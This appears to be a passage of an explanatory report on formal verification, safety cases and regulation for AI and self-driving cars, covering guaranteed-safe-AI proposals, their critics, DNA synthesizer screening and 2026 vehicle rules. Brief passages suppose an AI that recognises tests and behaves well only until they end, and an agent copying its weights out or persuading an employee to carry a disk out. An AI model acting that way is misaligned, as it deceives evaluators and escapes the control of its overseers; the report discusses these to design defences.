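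People may not question an assumption even when it is written down. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, and the design passed certification. A proof for a whole car might have hundreds of assumptions, and reviewers would not know in advance which one would fail. A warning also helps only if the system or its operators respond properly. The Warsaw crew had the wind on a display, and the Waymo car had already detected the water.

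### Why accidents cannot show how often assumptions fail

Investigated accidents are a selected sample. Investigators don't write official reports when the assumption holds, as when both landing gear legs take the load at once or everyone on a street uses the crosswalk. The cases above are even more selective, because each was chosen to illustrate a false assumption. They show that such failures happen and how, but fleet crash rates are a better guide to how often those failures cause harm.

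Even a complete list of crashes would not show how often assumptions fail. Suppose one assumption fails on one drive in 1,000, but only one failure in 10,000 leads to a crash. Another fails on one drive in 10 million and always leads to a crash. Each causes one crash in 10 million drives, although the first fails 10,000 times as often. If engineers can monitor both assumptions and log every failure, including the harmless ones, a few thousand drives should be enough to distinguish them.

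## Expert argument and survey on proofs for AI in the physical world

Some researchers want safety proofs for far more than trains and cars. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proofs are the only way for humans to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. They wanted laboratory machines, computer chips and drones to operate only if a proof showed that it was safe. One of their examples is "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens."

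### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that testing can establish little about an AI that is cleverer than its testers, because it might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or find a weakness that no tester thought of. A theorem holds against every opponent its assumptions allow. If a machine provably never releases a key without the right password, an attacker who stays within the assumptions cannot get the key without that password, however clever the attacker is. An AI can also write the proof without anyone having to trust the AI, since a proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

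In a later online discussion, Omohundro described the aim as designing systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". Such a proof covers only adversaries in that class. For example, a proof that a program never sends its secret key over the network does not cover an attacker who works out the key from the chip's power consumption, unless the proof's model of the chip includes power.

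David Dalrymple and more than a dozen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI, in their sense, has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

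This is the structure of the train proof, applied to AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work, including building the world model. They also allowed guarantees weaker than "never". The world model can be a whole set W of possible descriptions, and the proof can put a limit ε on the probability of harm:

P_w(harm) ≤ ε for every description w in W.

The engineers then don't need to know exactly how the world works, as long as W includes an accurate description. But their confidence in W limits the value of the guarantee. If there is a chance q that every description in W is wrong, the proof shows only that the overall risk is at most ε + q. If the engineers are 99% sure that W includes an accurate description, this bound is about 1%, and reducing ε from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes it.

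### Dickson's objections

In the 2024 Alignment Forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that these proposals will not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

One objection is that proofs are about symbols, whereas drones and viruses are physical. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

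Dickson concluded that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. The train proof is a counterexample to the claim about short periods, since it covers any number of decisions over any length of time.

Dickson also wrote that no engineered system has the guarantee these researchers want, which he took to be a failure rate of zero. He is right that nobody has an unconditional guarantee of zero failures, but in the passage on DNA that he quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a weaker guarantee, a proof that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound".

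He next objects that the worst threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a body for a year would therefore take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one and never affected each other.

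Developers of a chatbot that might spread misinformation face a different modelling problem, because they cannot know whether a reader will ignore an answer, post it online or put it in a political speech. Besides lacking a model, they lack a specification of misinformation, which Dickson says is hard to define because a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Even a perfect model of the body would need data about the particular body it describes. Google scientists reported in 2024 that they had mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

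These numbers show that nobody will simulate a whole person soon, but a safety proof doesn't always need a simulation. The braking proofs need only one number, the weakest braking the engineers are prepared to rely on, and don't model the atoms in the brake pads. Dickson's argument is therefore strong only where no such simple bound exists.

Viruses seem to be such a case. One of the weakened viruses in the oral polio vaccine differs from its disease-causing parent at only about ten of roughly 7,400 positions in its genome. A proof that a new virus closely resembles a harmless one would therefore establish little about whether it is safe.

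Dickson's remaining practical objection is that it is hard to know whether a proof applies to a particular machine. If a DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it cannot make a certain pathogen, the buyer still has to know that the machine they received matches the design in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of checking which system is producing the answers. Dickson expects such proofs to require intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

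Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer was that a machine can sign its messages with a secret key, which sensors erase if anyone opens the case. An inspector could then confirm from a distance that the machine is the original and that nobody has altered it. Banks already use tamper-resistant devices that work like this. The proof still takes for granted that, physically, the sensors detect every way in and nobody copied the key at the factory.

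### What a DNA synthesizer could guarantee

David Manheim, whose proposal for cars relied on RSS, replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than its supporters were making. Proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless would require simulating whole human bodies, but Manheim read the proposal as checking narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a synthesizer to make a known pathogen. In *proveably safe self driving cars* he suggested an even narrower guarantee, that the synthesizer's operators screen every order for possible misuse.

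The screening guarantee could have a short proof. Suppose the synthesizer makes only what is in its production queue, and its software adds a sequence to the queue only after a screening program has approved that exact sequence. The invariant is that every sequence in the queue has been approved. An empty queue satisfies this, and every permitted addition preserves it. The proof also has to show that no other program can alter the queue or change a sequence after approval, which is the kind of separation seL4 provides.

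How much this protects people depends on what the screening program approves:

| Claim | What the proof would have to cover | Prospect of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The machine's software | Good |
| The program approves no sequence containing a stretch of DNA from a given list | The screening program | Good |
| No approved sequence can harm anyone | Biology, and what people do with the DNA | Poor |

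DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible stretches of 50 letters. Biologists can list the dangerous stretches they know about but cannot test the rest, so no list can turn the middle claim into the last one.

Manheim proposes screening that strongly favors caution over accuracy and approves only orders that people are reasonably sure are safe. This is more practical for a synthesizer than for a car, because a synthesizer can always safely do nothing. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year and its program wrongly stops 5% of them. If a biologist needs 20 minutes to review each of those 50,000 orders, the reviews take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine or ten people. A car's safety guard with the same error rate would be unusable, because stopping on a motorway can kill somebody, whereas delaying an order mostly inconveniences a customer.

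Very cautious screening hinders research, though, because the sequences that nobody can be sure are safe include many of the new ones researchers most want to make. It also does nothing about synthesizers that lack the screening program. Manheim accepts that such guarantees will not stop people from acting unsafely in ways the guarantees do not cover.

Manheim is right that a useful proof about a DNA synthesizer does not require a model of the human body. But Tegmark and Omohundro did also make the stronger claim that Dickson criticizes, writing of AI systems that would release biochemical designs only after proving them safe for humans. Manheim considers Dickson's criticism of their more extreme claims partly reasonable. It matters what someone means by "provably safe DNA synthesis", because proving that a machine screens its orders is realistic, but proving that its products are harmless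 is not.

### An argument that began in 1979

Computer scientists and philosophers had argued about what proofs of programs can establish long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, a process that usually exposes errors. They described a Japanese and an American topologist who published contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Only a third proof, which supported the American, settled the matter.

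De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and boring. They also thought that a computer's verification of a program would deserve little trust, and that verifying real software would never be practical.

Proof checkers have made much of this outdated. Reading the 180 million lines that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries would take almost six years at one line a second without a break. Nobody has to read them, because a small program checks every step, and many people can examine and test that program. The social process still matters for whatever the checker takes as given. In Google's work on Signal, that was about 26,000 lines, which would take at least seven hours to read at the same speed and far longer to read critically.

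Another of their arguments has held up better. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by informal means. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, makes nearly the same point about AI, that a proof connects the program to the specification but not the specification to the world.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof about an algorithm can be conclusive because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, so we can learn only from experience whether the computer will do what the algorithm requires. He concluded that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter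 to the journal, protesting that he had attacked a caricature of their field. Manheim makes much the same complaint about Dickson.

Intel's Pentium processor illustrated Fetzer's point in 1994. Because of missing entries in a table inside the chip, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. A program that relied on this division could have been proved correct and still given a wrong answer. Chipmakers responded by applying formal verification to the circuits that do arithmetic. A proof about the circuit design would have exposed the missing entries, but not a physical defect in one particular chip, such as a speck of dust.

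Engineers can therefore extend a proof from the algorithm to the machine code and then to the circuit, but below that they have to rely on measurement. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, lists the match between the formal description and the deployed system among the things every proof depends on. It concludes, more mildly than Fetzer, that such limits are "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful", which is the better reading of his argument. He showed that no proof can guarantee a physical result unconditionally, but the people who proved the train controller safe never claimed such a guarantee.

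### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. In his reply to Dickson's post, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Their prediction has come true and, if anything, was too cautious. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, published in August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can check by computer in minutes.

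The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which grew out of Dalrymple's ideas. The revised *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* also states that frontier AI advanced faster than expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning AI models, and it moved the money to the programme's tools.

Dickson predicted that AI would greatly help with verification against serious threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. He reasoned that an AGI would be like an additional human expert, and that human experts had already spent millions of hours modeling physics and biology without getting close to what these proofs need.

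Dickson's prediction already looks wrong for threats to software. Claude, which is not a superintelligence, wrote the library proofs that Anthropic presents as a defence against AI that can easily find and exploit bugs. The prediction has not failed in the same way for biology. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but he thought the main difficulty lay in models, specifications and data. AI may speed up much of that work too, as it did when agents translated CPython into Lean. But learning what a virus does to people over five years still takes five years, unless someone finds a reliable way to learn it sooner.

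Specifications are scarce even for ordinary programs. Mike Dodds, who works at the formal-methods company Galois, titled his 2025 essay on the subject *Specifications Don't Exist*. The software that runs a language model is an exception. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that calculates the next token (a word or part of one) as an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens, and that function is the specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build this software with machine-checked proofs.

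Such a proof would be valuable because it would rule out bugs that silently change a model's answers, but it would not show that the answers are safe. If a model's weights lead it to recommend ten times the right dose of a medicine, software that meets the specification will produce that recommendation. To prove the advice safe, engineers would need a specification of safe medical advice, and Keystone's specification does not cover medicine.

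### What surveys of experts can show

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress further work was likely to bring. Most areas received ratings from only a fraction of the group.

The experts disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures." Twelve people rated it, and the variance of their ratings, a measure of spread, was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for overseeing and monitoring AI agents. Random ratings on a five-point scale would have an average variance of 2. The experts' ratings were more spread out than that, which happens when many people choose the extremes. For example, five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s would give the tractability variance of 2.97.

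An average rating would hide this split. The experts may disagree about whether verification works, or they may have had different things in mind. The area includes both robust and provable designs, and an expert thinking of a proved network filter would reasonably rate it higher than one thinking of a proof that a robot never hurts anybody. The survey also predates the AI-written proofs of 2026, so its tractability ratings may be out of date.

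*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests several projects in formal verification, including reliable audit logs, strict boundaries between AI agents, and proof that an AI's rewritten version of a program behaves like the original. These all concern properties of computers and networks.

One suggestion is a verified network that guarantees an AI agent never uploads more than a set amount of data. With a limit of 1 GB a day, an agent that tried to copy a 1,000 GB model to an outside computer would need nearly three years. A limit like this suits proof well because checking it only requires counting bytes, so the guarantee holds however clever the agent is. It fails if the data can leave by another route, for instance if the agent persuades an employee to carry a disk out.

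Some specialists are more optimistic. *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a 2025 position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that formal methods justify more trust than bug-finding and benchmarks can. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a June 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, made a similar case. Its abstract disputes the common view that these methods cannot scale to the most capable AI, and reports results on chatbots, AI agents and autonomous driving. But both compare formal methods with ordinary testing, and a method can give much better evidence than a benchmark without coming close to proving that a drone will never injure anyone.

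Expert opinion is a reasonable guide to which research to fund, but it cannot settle whether a particular claim has a proof. Even if every expert in the 2025 survey believed that a car could be made never to hit a pedestrian, they would be wrong, because a fast car cannot stop in time for a child who steps out 2 m ahead. Opinion is more useful for judging a proof's assumptions, such as whether a list of dangerous DNA is reasonably complete or how weak a car's brakes might become. Those questions require virologists and brake engineers rather than a survey of AI specialists.

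## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Regulators allow self-driving cars on the road without a full safety proof. Most newer rules instead require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company can include a proof, but most of its evidence comes from tests, road data and records of how the company works. Engineers rely on industry standards to decide what evidence to collect.

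### Four standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a corroded connector that cuts off the brake signal. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. The standard recommends formal verification of software at levels C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It recommends testing software against its requirements more strongly, and at every level, so a carmaker can comply without formally verifying its software.

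ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed, as when low sun hides a stopped lorry from a working camera. Developers look for known and unknown unsafe situations and try to make both rarer. The standard does not require proofs. One proof can cover a whole family of known situations, but nobody can model an unknown one. Zhao and colleagues consider testing on sampled scenarios better for discovering unknown situations.

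ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components and their training data, but leaves formal verification optional. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers the whole product, including its maintenance and any remote staff. It sets no pass mark, but requires the developer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics. The developer may use any kind of evidence, including proofs, but must explain why it supports the claim.

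All four standards are poorly suited to end-to-end driving. They assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail, but Ghalan and colleagues point out that such lists are hardest to make for the networks that drive best.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but a narrower one. MISRA, a group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, covered only ISO 26262 in its first guidance on safety arguments in 2019, according to its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). The group has since worked on ISO 21448 and on cars with high or full automation. For driver assistance, companies could often make their case by collecting the documents that the standards required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this is no longer enough for automated driving, where the company also has to explain how the documents together show that the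 car is safe.

### Where a proof can replace a test

Aircraft developers get more credit for a proof than carmakers do. DO-333 is a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It lets developers use formal analysis to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet with tests or reviews. They must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and they must justify every assumption. They still have to run tests on the real computer. Before the supplement came out, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380. ISO 26262 has no such supplement, so a carmaker that pays for a proof may have to pay for most of the tests as well.

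Railway practice favours proof more strongly. EN 50128, for many years the main European standard for railway software, highly recommended formal proof at its two most demanding safety levels, though developers could choose other approved combinations of methods. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, engineers proved about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code correct and skipped unit tests. They reported finding no errors in that code afterwards.

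The aviation and rail industries can accept proofs as evidence because a proof only has to show that the software meets its requirements. Other engineers decide whether those requirements make the aircraft or railway safe. A carmaker could also prove that its braking software meets its requirements, but it would still need other evidence to support its claims about pedestrians.

### A safety case in miniature

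*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Formal methods are one of its seven families of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and operational data.

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one city district. One claim in its safety case is that a car approaching a stationary vehicle hits it less than once in a million approaches. The company splits this into three sub-claims:

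| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failure rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller:** the car stops in time if it overestimates the distance by at most 1 m and can brake at 6 m/s² or more | A computer-checked proof | Zero under these conditions |
| **Perception:** the car detects every stationary vehicle in time and overestimates its distance by at most 1 m | 300,000 test approaches, no failures | Below 10 per million |
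| **Operational domain:** the car can brake at 6 m/s² or more wherever and whenever it drives | Road data with grip measurements for 6 million approaches, all high enough | Below 0.5 per million |

The last two rates come from the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, which gives an upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the proof is right, the car can hit a stationary vehicle only when the perception or domain claim is false. The collision rate is therefore below 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 per million. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can have at least 90% confidence in the total.

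The total risk is about one collision in 95,000 approaches, ten times too high for the top claim of one per million. Perception accounts for most of that risk, so more work on the controller would not help. The company could bring the total down to one per million by completing 6 million test approaches without a failure, or it could claim only the one in 95,000.

Even 6 million tests would support the claim only if they resembled the approaches the car will make. If every lorry in the tests was upright, the tests would give little reason to believe the car can detect one lying on its side.

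The sub-claims must also be consistent with each other. *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* (Nenchev, 2024) describes how developers write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Suppose the perception team measures the distance to the centre of a parked car, but the controller's proof uses the distance to its rear bumper. For a 5 m car, the estimate is 2.5 m too large. The allowance covers 1 m of this, so the robotaxi may need another 1.5 m to stop, even though each team has good evidence for its own claim.

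According to Nenchev, an engineer at BMW, even after every kind of testing it remains uncertain whether engineers have found all the relevant driving situations, written a complete set of requirements, and divided those requirements correctly among the components. He finds that developers mostly limit formal verification to simple controllers for following a vehicle, keeping a lane or changing lanes. The proof in the miniature case also covers a simple controller of this kind.

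A full safety case contains many such fragments. HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-engineering company, proposes in its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that a regulator should receive a description of the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the test results, evidence about the company's safety management, and an argument that all this is enough. Safety cases for newer designs have more to cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) constructs one for SimLingo, a research system that can take instructions in ordinary language. This ability creates a hazard that older systems did not have, because a passenger can tell the car to hurry.

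### Legal requirements in late 2026

The law differs between countries mainly in whether anyone has to approve the evidence before the car goes on the road.

| Rules | What the company must show | To whom | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | A safety case, audited safety management, credible tests and monitoring after release | A type-approval authority | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
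| EU type approval | Performance, test results and documentation of the system's safety | A national type-approval authority | Free of unreasonable safety risks |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | The car can drive itself safely and legally | The Secretary of State for Transport, in addition to type approval | Careful and competent human drivers |
| US federal law | The car meets the ordinary vehicle standards | Nobody in advance, as makers certify their own cars | None specific to automated driving |
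| California | Test results and the maker's certification that the cars are safe for public roads | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No numerical benchmark |

A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from July 30 to object to one of them, Regulation 185. It will come into force around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

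The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include EU countries, Japan and the UK. Countries that apply such a regulation recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a non-binding template under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the template into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

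According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. This lets companies present unusual evidence, including proofs, but leaves much to the authority's judgement. In October 2026, according to the same source, British officials pointed out that some of the requirements have no provisions for assessing them.

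The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under these rules, performance requirements and tests are not enough for systems this complex, so manufacturers must also document why their system is free of unreasonable risk. The original version gave an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At the average US speed of 31 mph, that is one death per 310 million miles, less than a third of the average US death rate.

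No company could show by test driving that it meets this target before it sells its first car. The zero-failure rule requires 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 test cars 34 years of driving day and night. The company must therefore rely on other evidence, such as less serious crashes, simulations and proofs.

Zhao and colleagues quote a 2021 German law that requires automated cars to have an accident-prevention system "designed to avoid and reduce damage". The Uber car in Tempe would probably have failed this requirement, because its software did not brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

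In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the legal test, but the government is still working out how to apply it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) proposes the principles the Secretary of State will use, and the department has promised a later consultation on the authorisation process. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving cars. The department accepts that it would be "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions".

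The United States has no federal approval stage. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to unconventional designs, including automated vehicles, but a car could meet all of them and still drive badly. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, and the public can comment until July 2027. NHTSA's main power over driving comes after release, when it can investigate faults and order recalls.

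California requires manufacturers to get permission before they deploy driverless cars. A manufacturer must give the DMV a summary of its testing and certify that, based on the results, it is satisfied that the cars are safe for the state's roads. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well.

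### What a careful and competent driver would do

A car can meet the UN and British benchmark even if it hits a child who steps out too close for any driver to stop. Meeting the benchmark therefore doesn't require the false claim that a car never hits anyone.

The benchmark may also allow crashes that a machine could avoid. Suppose a careful driver takes one second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². At 8 m/s (18 mph), this driver needs 12 m to stop. If a child appears 10 m ahead, the driver travels 8 m before braking and hits the child at 5.7 m/s. A self-driving car that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard needs 8 m, so it stops in time. A slower system that hit the child at 5.7 m/s would still meet the benchmark, because it did as well as the human driver.

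Some respondents to earlier British consultations thought the "competent and careful" standard was too low for this reason. Others said that it is already higher than the average driver's standard, and that a stricter one would delay cars that could save lives. In one of these consultations, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it.

Crash statistics cannot easily show whether a car meets this benchmark, because they do not identify which drivers were careful and competent. If such drivers crash half as often as average, a fleet that crashes 30% less often than average would still crash 40% more often than they do. It would improve road safety but fail to meet the benchmark. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's crash record as encouraging, but that record mainly shows how the cars compare with average drivers.

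Under proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they interpret the benchmark. They could use different approaches, and the authorities would not presume any of them to be better. One company might calculate what a model driver with a one-second reaction time would do, while another might compare crash rates. This flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows the best method, but it lets companies propose how their own systems are judged.

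### Who checks the argument

Nancy Leveson, whose work on software accidents also led her to doubt proofs of code, criticised safety cases in 2011. She wrote that people who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

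The usual remedy is independent assessment. UL 4600 requires it, and Lee and colleagues describe government bodies or accredited companies checking whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported its approval without reading the reports. Independence helps only if the assessors have the time, skill and incentive to look for faults. For the robotaxi, assessors should choose perception tests with overturned lorries and low winter sun, rather than only count the company's 300,000 successes.

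A proof checker will reject any false step this bias causes, but the bias can still affect which assumptions people choose for a formal proof.

Assessors also depend on developers for information. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company sent NHTSA a report that left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Regulators learned of the dragging only because they eventually saw video of the crash.

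With access to the software, regulators could check some evidence without relying on the company's account of it. Ghalan and colleagues note that an assessor who has a network's weights can repeat a bound-propagation calculation. A regulator could likewise rerun a machine-checked proof. Companies may be reluctant to hand over the weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. British officials expect a related problem if suppliers get approval for driving systems and then sell them to several carmakers, because a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker.

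Even full access may not reveal why an end-to-end network made a particular decision. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the causes of accidents.

The other response to these criticisms is to monitor cars after release. Regulation 185 requires cars to record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers to monitor their cars and report serious events. The British Act adds an annual assessment of the self-driving fleet and an independent investigation function. Monitoring can reveal a false assumption that everybody missed before release, as it did with Waymo's cars and school buses, but only after the public has been exposed to the fault.

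Regulators therefore want to spot problems before they cause crashes. In October, the European Commission presented the UN group with research that tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best warning sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this measure would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time.

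Such a measure is of limited use for judging single events because crashes are rare. Suppose an alarm based on it catches 80% of dangerous stretches of driving and wrongly flags 20% of normal ones. If one stretch in 10,000 is dangerous, there are about 2,500 false alarms for every real one. A regulator could still use the measure to notice that a software update had made a whole fleet follow other vehicles more closely, and ask the company why.
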